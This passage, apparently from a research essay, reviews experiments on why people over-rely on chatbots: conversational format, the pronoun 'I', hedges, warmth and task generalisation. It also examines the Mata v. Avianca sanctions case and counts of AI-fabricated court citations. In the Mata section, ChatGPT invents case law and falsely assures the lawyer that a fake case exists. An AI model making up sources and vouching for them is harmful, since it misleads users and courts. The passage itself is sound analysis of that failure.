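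People can reread text but not speech, which could explain why the voice assistant did badly even if conversation made no difference. The chatbot is a better test of the dialogue format because its answers were also text. But in the video those answers appeared gradually, and perhaps people look back less while more words are still arriving. If so, the animation caused the weaker discernment, and a chatbot that showed its whole answer at once might not have that effect.

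### Did people feel they were talking to someone?

Anderl and colleagues also measured social presence, or how much people felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. On a scale of 1 to 7, the chatbot averaged 3.72 in the first experiment and 3.53 in the second, while the encyclopedia averaged 2.49 and 2.56. People who reported more social presence also found the information more credible, which is consistent with people believing the chatbot because it seemed like a conversation partner.

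The evidence that social presence made the answers more believable is only a correlation. The researchers asked about social presence after people had rated all the answers, so those who found the answers convincing may then have decided that something intelligent was behind them. Social presence also doesn't explain how the formats ranked on credibility. The voice assistant scored slightly lower on social presence than the chatbot (3.26 and 3.41), yet people found its information more credible in the first experiment and about equally credible in the second.

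When the researchers adjusted for social presence, ease of understanding and enjoyment, the difference in credibility between the encyclopedia and the conversational formats didn't shrink much. They suggest that some of these influences cancelled others out. For instance, the voice assistant was harder to follow, which would lower its credibility, while its social presence would raise it. This could be true, but as the researchers say, testing it would require varying social presence directly. They propose doing this by reminding readers that humans wrote the encyclopedia text, or by making a voice sound more mechanical.

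When asked which sources they trusted in general, participants rated online encyclopedias highest. So a person can trust Wikipedia more than ChatGPT in general and still be more likely to miss a mistake in ChatGPT's answer. Removing the brand names did not detectably change how participants rated the answers, which suggests that ChatGPT's reputation had little to do with the result.

Participants in these experiments watched what looked like someone else's conversation, on subjects they hadn't chosen, instead of having their own. Anderl and colleagues think real interaction would strengthen the effect, because people would feel more social presence. But interaction might also weaken the effect, since users can ask a follow-up question when something looks odd. Anderl's team also cites an experiment by Martin Huschens and co-authors in which people found Wikipedia, ChatGPT and a plain text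 page equally credible when the conversational features were less noticeable.

### False health claims in a chat and on a forum

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used still images to avoid the problem of animated typing. Their 405 participants, mostly women and mostly recruited through a Polish university, read four short health texts. Some saw the claims as an online article, some saw the same claims as a conversation with ChatGPT, and some as a forum post. The two false texts promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. The two true texts said that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections and that warm foot baths can help reduce a fever.

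Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

| Format | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| Chatbot conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

(The article's discernment differs slightly from the gap between its two averages because of rounding.)

The format had no detectable effect on ratings of true claims, which suggests that the chat made people worse at doubting false claims rather than making everything more believable. Discernment in the chatbot group was little more than half that in the article group. Still, false claims were rated below the midpoint of 3 on average in every format, so readers on the whole leaned towards rejecting them.

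The forum result suggests that the effect isn't limited to AI. Like a chatbot, a forum post answers a particular person's question, but readers know that a human wrote it. They found false claims significantly more credible there than in the chatbot conversation. But the forum page also showed voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise. Either could have made the false claims more convincing, so the difference in credibility may have little to do with dialogue.

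The article also had a photograph and sharing buttons, so the experiment compared whole page designs. It can't show whether chats and forums make readers less wary or articles make them more wary, perhaps because they have seen so much dubious health news in that form.

The exact numbers are uncertain for other reasons too. The study used only two false texts, so an odd reaction to one of them could account for much of the result. Before the analysis, the researchers removed 49 people who misidentified the format they had seen. People who barely notice a format may be less affected by it, so the effect could be smaller among ordinary readers. The forum group ended up with 118 people, compared with 141 and 146 in the others. If more people in one group failed the check, the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

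Experience with chatbots didn't seem to make people more skeptical of the false claims. Among those who saw the chatbot conversation, people who often used language models rated the claims about as credible as people who rarely did.

Together, these experiments support Shah and Bender's claim about conversational systems better than the sources Shah and Bender cited in 2022. They kept the errors identical, as a fair comparison requires. But they compared a chat with a single page of text, which is already a synthesized answer, rather than with a list of ranked results. Participants also rated credibility but didn't have to choose a treatment or otherwise act on a false claim.

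### "Here's what I found"

The pronoun is easier to isolate because an experimenter can change it without changing anything else. Cohn and colleagues tested this with 2,165 American adults, who asked a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest. Half of each group also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud.

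Overall, the pronoun "I" had no detectable effect on how accurate the answers seemed, how trustworthy people found the system or how human it seemed. The exceptions were medication, where people rated answers with "I" as more accurate, and careers, where they rated them as less accurate. Cohn and colleagues speculate that people took "I" as a sign of expertise when the answer was full of details about drugs, and of personal opinion when it was about careers.

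Researchers who found that a chatbot's use of "I" increased trust in information about medication recommend that designers consider alternatives. But "I" made people more careful with careers advice, so the same reasoning would favor keeping it there. These mixed results are weak support for a general rule about pronouns.

It's also a weak test of how chatbots talk, because the wording changed only in the introduction to each answer. The researchers acknowledge that people may have stopped reading the introduction after seeing it many times. A chatbot that writes "I think", "I'd avoid" and "I'm glad you asked" throughout a long exchange might have a larger effect.

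Hearing the voice as well as reading the text had a clearer effect, raising ratings of accuracy. This fits the voice assistant result, although these participants still had the text in front of them. However, the voice didn't change how trustworthy participants found the system overall or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The study didn't compare true answers with false ones, so the higher ratings may not mean that people became worse at spotting mistakes.

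In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also report that speech raised perceived accuracy and "I" had no general effect, this time among 1,530 adults. The study used the same design as the 2024 experiment and may have included some of the same participants, so it may not independently confirm the earlier result. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system less than older generations did and rated its answers as less accurate.

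Other research cited in the 2024 paper suggests that the effect of a voice on behaviour depends on how well the system performs. In one experiment, people invested more money with a system that spoke in a standard southern English accent than with one that had a regional accent such as Liverpool's, but only when the system was giving them good returns.

How people describe a system, as opposed to how it talks, may not affect trust much either. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, 2024) reports a survey of 954 people who read about fictitious AI products in either human-like or plainly technical language. The human-like descriptions didn't make them more likely to trust the products overall.

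This is unsurprising if deference doesn't depend on a first-person voice. Students accepted wrong answers from a calculator that had no voice. And when Nass and Moon reviewed their research on social responses to computers in 2000, they said one reason people know a computer isn't human is that it doesn't call itself "I".

### When "I" makes people doubt

A chatbot can also use the first person to admit doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such hedges by asking 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and attributed to an invented "AI system A". Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Participants who saw them answered less accurately than those who did not.

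One group saw the AI answers with no hedges. In a second group, half of the answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a third, half began with impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group got no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate that an answer was more likely to be wrong.

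People who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the system 80.9% of the time. Agreement was significantly lower with first-person hedges, at 74.8%. With impersonal hedges it was 77.6%, but the difference from the no-hedge group could be due to chance. People who answered without the system gave the same answer as it did 58.4% of the time.

The main result is that first-person hedges lower agreement, but it doesn't show that "I" works better than "it", because the 2.8-point difference between the two kinds of hedge could be due to chance. For the questions the system got wrong, the table shows how often people gave the same wrong answer. These rates follow from the paper's accuracy figures because each question had only two possible answers.

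| Group | Wrong answers without a hedge | Wrong answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no hedges | 67.0% | not tested |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half the answers | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half the answers | 67.2% | 52.0% |
| Saw no AI answers | 35.3% | not tested |

When the system sounded sure of itself, people relied on it far too much, and its wrong answers raised their error rate from 35.3% to 67.0%. Hedging reduced this effect considerably, but people still made more errors with a hedged wrong answer than with no answer.

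People in the first-person group also seem to have been more wary of wrong answers that had no hedge. They adopted 56.4% of these, against about 67% in the other two groups that used the system. "I'm not sure" may lead people to doubt the system, while "It's not clear" may raise doubts about the particular question. Participants' explanations fit this reading. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed its limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

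This explanation is tentative, because the analysis of wrong answers covered only four questions and wasn't planned in advance. But it would also account for the larger effect an impersonal hedge had on the answer it was attached to. Across right and wrong answers combined, an impersonal hedge lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

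Hedges can also make people less likely to accept correct answers. When the system was right, an impersonal hedge reduced participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, while a first-person hedge reduced it only from 92.2% to 89.2%. This chatbot hedged at random, and hedging would presumably do more good and less harm if it occurred mostly when the chatbot was wrong.

Companies may not like first-person hedges, because people who had seen them were less willing to use the system in future. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges and 3.36 among those who saw impersonal ones. One participant called it "very non-committal". But the hedges did encourage some checking. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

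### Confidence matters more than the pronoun

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases, only some of which use "I".

| How the answer began | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "With high certainty it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

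The degree of confidence matters far more here than the pronoun, which makes almost no difference. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each rests on about 25 judgments. That is too few to detect a small effect of "I", but enough to show the large gap between doubt and certainty.

Kim and colleagues think the first person may amplify whatever message it carries, making "I'm not sure" a stronger warning, and "I'm sure" a stronger reassurance, than impersonal wording would be. They base this partly on marketing research in which people found "I feel like" more persuasive than "It feels like". They also describe an earlier experiment with a program called ShapeBot, in which how much people relied on the program depended both on whether it called itself "I" or used its name and on whether it said "thinks" or "knows".

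Xiao and colleagues group pronouns and hedges together as simple language cues that make a program seem human. That may be reasonable for designers who want to control how human a chatbot seems, but these cues can have opposite effects on deference. And in the experiment on medical questions, the system seemed no more human when it said "I'm not sure" than when it didn't hedge.

### Warm, capable or both?

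A chatbot can use the first person and still be cold. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's manner by giving different instructions to Gemini 2.0, a Google language model. Their 115 participants, many of them students, typed their own questions on an assigned topic. For 58 of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to minimal, medium or maximal, in every combination.

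The other 57 talked to a chatbot that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone else is feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the ratings changed between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Quality | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | within chance |
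| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | within chance | +0.49 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but had no detectable effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. These results fit poorly with the theory that people defer to chatbots because they mistake them for people.

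Cognitive empathy may have raised trust by making the chatbot seem more capable, since correctly working out what is bothering someone is a useful skill. It raised competence ratings by about 0.8 points, while affective empathy had no clear effect on them.

Trusting a more competent chatbot is sensible if its answers really are better, and a chatbot instructed to be incompetent presumably gave worse ones. The ratings can't show over-reliance because the researchers didn't test whether people accepted wrong answers. The ratings would be more worrying if people judged competence from fluent, well-organised prose, since false answers can be written that way too.

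Increasing a chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium produced nearly all of the gain in trust, and increasing it further had no detectable effect. However, in a 199-person experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a friendlier version of a chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Warmth may affect what people accept more than it affects the trust they report.

Asking for advice about relationships or a healthy lifestyle also made people rate the chatbot as more human-like than asking about biology or American history did, but they didn't trust it any more.

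## Does answering on every subject lead people to trust a chatbot where it is weak?

Nobody can ask a calculator about a rash, and the expert system MYCIN covered only certain infections, so people could easily tell what those tools were for. A chatbot answers questions about rashes, tax and medieval poetry in the same fluent prose, whether or not it is good at the subject. Critics worry that someone who gets a well-written letter from a chatbot will then trust it about a drug dose.

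This wide range could do harm by raising over-reliance, or only by raising the number of questions people bring to the chatbot.

### More mistakes at the same rate

In this invented example, someone asks a single-subject tool 200 questions a year, and 5% of its answers are wrong. She then switches to a chatbot that is equally accurate on those 200 questions and asks it another 800 on other subjects, where 10% of its answers are wrong.

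| Invented case | Questions | Wrong answers | Over-reliance | Mistakes adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-subject tool | 200 | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Single-subject tool, trusted more | 200 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Chatbot | 1,000 | 90 | 60% | 54 |

Raising over-reliance from 60% to 90% adds three mistakes. Asking about more subjects adds 48, although she defers no more than before. An experiment that measured only over-reliance would find no difference between the first tool and the chatbot.

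The 48 extra mistakes aren't necessarily extra harm, because without the chatbot she would have had to answer those 800 questions some other way. If she had guessed or asked a friend and got 64 of them wrong, using the chatbot might leave her better off. Handing over more decisions does harm only where the chatbot is worse than whatever it replaces.

### How people generalise from one answer

Whether a chatbot's range leads people to over-rely on it depends on how they judge it on subjects where they haven't tried it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these judgments in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They begin with two imaginary models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus.

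Suppose a user has 100 questions in each of three areas of mathematics, including arithmetic. She correctly decides that the first model is good only at arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets no wrong answers. She wrongly decides that the second is good at all mathematics, gives it all 300 and gets 100 wrong answers. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but she gets more wrong answers from it because its abilities are harder to guess.

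The researchers ran a survey to find out how people guess. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 test tasks in fields such as law, mathematics and literature, and the survey produced 18,972 before-and-after judgments.

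For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained a program to predict when people would, and it gave a low chance that a right answer about a TV sitcom would affect people's confidence in a model's arithmetic. It also predicted more revisions after wrong answers than after right ones. These results count against the simplest version of the worry, that one success makes people trust a model on everything.

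People did misjudge how well a model would do on related subjects. Those who saw a model correctly calculate a figure in economics became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2, a Meta model, got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. Current models can presumably do both, though they may be uneven in other ways.

The paper also reports that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people expect too much of them. To test this, the researchers scored people's predicted beliefs about eight models. If *b* is the belief that a model will answer a question correctly, then:

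score when the model is right = *b*

score when the model is wrong = α × (1 − *b*)

The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. A weight of 1 suits someone who uses a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and a weight of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers divided each model's average score by the highest possible average. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at a weight of 1 (0.569) and lowest at a weight of 99 (0.379). Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest at a weight of 99 (0.392).

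The gap of 0.013 is small, and it is based on only 500 pairs of questions and on the program's predictions of what people would believe. At a weight of 99, the score also depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions the model gets wrong, and not on how many it gets wrong. So GPT-4's last place doesn't mean that people would adopt more mistakes from GPT-4 than from Alpaca.

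### One assistant, three tasks

Vafa's participants saw one answer at a time. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether longer experience with an assistant on one task affects trust in it on the next. The 240 American participants did ten exercises in each of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The same simulated assistant offered help throughout, and was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The researchers varied the order of the tasks.

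In each exercise, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. The researchers interpret this as trust carrying over between unrelated tasks. But some people are more optimistic about machines than others, and would give higher estimates both before and after a change of task. When the researchers compared each participant's estimates only with that person's own average, the link almost disappeared. That comparison is weak, though, because each person changed tasks only twice, and it tends to understate carry-over.

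The assistant's actual accuracy is a better test, because the researchers controlled it. According to the paper's appendix, each extra 10 points of accuracy in one task raised the starting estimate for the next by 0.9 points. So people who had just used the assistant at its best (90%) would start about 5 points higher than those who had used it at its worst (30%). Judging by how closely estimates and choices were related, a 5-point difference would make people only about 2 percentage points more likely to let the assistant answer.

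This suggests that carry-over exists but is small. It can also lower trust, since people who start with a task the assistant does badly will expect less of it on a task it does well. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. An assistant that is right 30% of the time when choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" does worse than a coin toss, so it's reasonable to wonder whether it can plan a trip.

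Impressions of a chatbot may carry over from one subject to another more strongly outside the laboratory. These participants learned the right answer after every exercise, yet revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never find out that it was wrong, so an impression from an earlier subject could last much longer.

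Participants also had to choose before they saw the assistant's answer, so the experiment measures how many decisions people hand over. It can't show whether they would have accepted a wrong answer after reading it.

People seem to trust a chatbot less on tasks where its weaknesses are well known. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed university students, who trusted ChatGPT to summarise, write code and find information, but not to cite references. But students who thought better of its references also trusted it more overall. Their opinion of the references may have affected their trust in it for other tasks, or they may have just liked ChatGPT.

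### Do weak answers look weak?

People wouldn't need to know a chatbot's weak subjects in advance if its answers on those subjects read differently. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell how likely an answer is to be right. Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States read answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

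The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its answer and which users don't normally see. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read ordinary explanations gave the right one a higher estimate only about 59% or 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. So the models' calculations contained a good deal of information about where they were weak, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

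Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This was partly because the researchers included an unusually large number of questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half right. People used to a better success rate would reasonably expect more.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no more discerning. In the second experiment, the long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, giving only the answer and how sure the model was. By the same measure, participants told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a chatbot writes a full paragraph on every subject, people may therefore trust it more than they should on subjects where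 the paragraph adds nothing.

Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of their answers matched the model's, counting both its right and wrong answers. Following the model was usually sensible. When people overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The researchers then selected the cases in which an explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the confidence was low. In these cases people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Someone who knows no physics may learn that a physics answer is doubtful and still not know the right one.

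Steyvers and colleagues found that chatbot users can't easily see where a model is weak. They didn't test web pages, so their results don't show that search users are better at spotting a weak source. A confident page by someone who knows little about the subject may be just as hard to judge.

### What the lawyer did in *Mata v. Avianca*

The invented court cases in *Mata v. Avianca* are the usual example of trust in a chatbot outside its competence. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), reconstructed what happened. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

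Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research database gave him limited access to federal cases. After finding nothing useful there, he tried ChatGPT. He had never used it and thought it was "like a super search engine". According to a press report that Washington Courts reproduces, he believed it had greater reach than standard databases.

He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing. It gave a general explanation that supported this position but cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", and later to "show me more cases". None of these requests allowed for the possibility that no such cases existed, and ChatGPT made some up.

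Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's database but couldn't find the full text of another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He told the court that he had supposed such a case might be unpublished or hard to get. According to Inner City Press's notes from the hearing, he said he had thought some cases couldn't be found on Google.

If his account is true, searching for the case didn't work as a check because he believed ChatGPT had a wider range than other tools. Failing to find the case should have been strong evidence that it didn't exist, but it proves very little to someone who thinks the chatbot can reach documents that Google can't. None of the experiments above tested whether range could raise over-reliance in this way.

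Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". It is unclear whether this was the naive attempt at checking that people often describe, because his accounts of when he asked differ. His first affidavit suggested that he asked before submitting the case to the court. He later swore that he asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, by which time he strongly suspected the case was fake.

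The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after both Avianca's lawyers and the court had failed to find them. He also called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz had kept believing in the cases for as long as he claimed. Schwartz had an obvious reason to say that a chatbot had misled him, so his testimony is poor evidence of how much he trusted it.

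A close reader could have noticed that something was wrong with the fake *Varghese* opinion. It starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a different man's complaint about being denied boarding. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing, read it for style and looked up none of the cases. He relied on Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years, and there is no evidence that he asked how Schwartz had done the research.

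*Mata* is a poor example of trust carrying over from one subject to another, because Schwartz had no earlier successes with ChatGPT. He seems to have expected it to work like a search engine, which shows documents that somebody has written. ChatGPT's range also mattered, because it gave him an answer when his firm's database had nothing he could use.

### Two thousand cases and no rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded its total in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the software vendor Vaquill have noted it since.

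| Date | Cases in the database | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| June 2026 | 1,545 | TinyApps |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are in the United States. The total has grown nearly nineteenfold in about 17 months, but this doesn't show that lawyers have become more deferential. Willison points out in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only cases in which a court decision confirmed the problem. It leaves out lawyers who look up a citation, find nothing and delete it, as well as those whose fake citations nobody notices. Like the news reports of satnav accidents, it therefore doesn't show how often people over-rely on the technology.

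The same growth could occur if lawyers checked as often as before but used AI for nineteen times as many filings. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become more alert to fake citations, which would raise the count even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, examined 114 cases and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. They may have had poor access to legal databases, as Schwartz did, or nobody to check their work. But we can't tell whether such lawyers are less careful than others without knowing what share of AI-assisted court work they do.

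Narrower tools don't solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested AI tools built for legal research. These tools retrieve real documents before they answer, but still made things up 17% to 33% of the time. These figures don't measure over-reliance, but lawyers could well trust a product built for them more than they trust ChatGPT.

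### Search engines cover every subject too

People typed questions about rashes, tax and poetry into search engines long before chatbots existed, so the range of subjects alone can't explain why chatbots would get more deference than search. This also weakens the argument about the number of decisions, since people would otherwise have asked Google many of the questions they now ask a chatbot. The increase has to come from jobs that people didn't give to a search engine, such as writing a letter to a landlord or choosing between two job offers.

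Covering many subjects might still affect trust more when one source gives all the answers. Search results come from many sites with their own reputations, and someone who likes a recipe site has no particular reason to trust a clinic's page. A chatbot gives both the recipes and the medical advice. But search users may also transfer trust from one subject to another, because the same engine ranks the recipes and the clinics, and the experiments with reordered results show that people favour whatever it puts first. Biswas and colleagues had no group using a search engine, so their results can't show which tool leads people to transfer more trust.

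Search engines also show some of their gaps. A search for a court case that doesn't exist should turn up no such case, as it did for Schwartz. Other gaps are harder to see because unreliable pages fill them, as happened with the false story about an "engineered famine".

Narrow tools are another reason to doubt that a chatbot's range of subjects much affects how often people defer to it. Most people in the simulator followed the satnav's instruction to make an illegal turn, and most students accepted the calculator's smaller errors, though each tool does only one job. People may trust a tool more if it has a long record of success in one field than if it has a mixed record in many.

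A direct test would give two groups the same wrong medical answer from the same assistant. One group would have used it only for medical questions, and the other would also have had good help from it with letters and recipes. Two more groups would see the same error on a page of search results, with the same difference in their earlier experience. If Biswas and colleagues' figures are a guide, good help with letters and recipes would make people only slightly more likely to accept the assistant's mistake.
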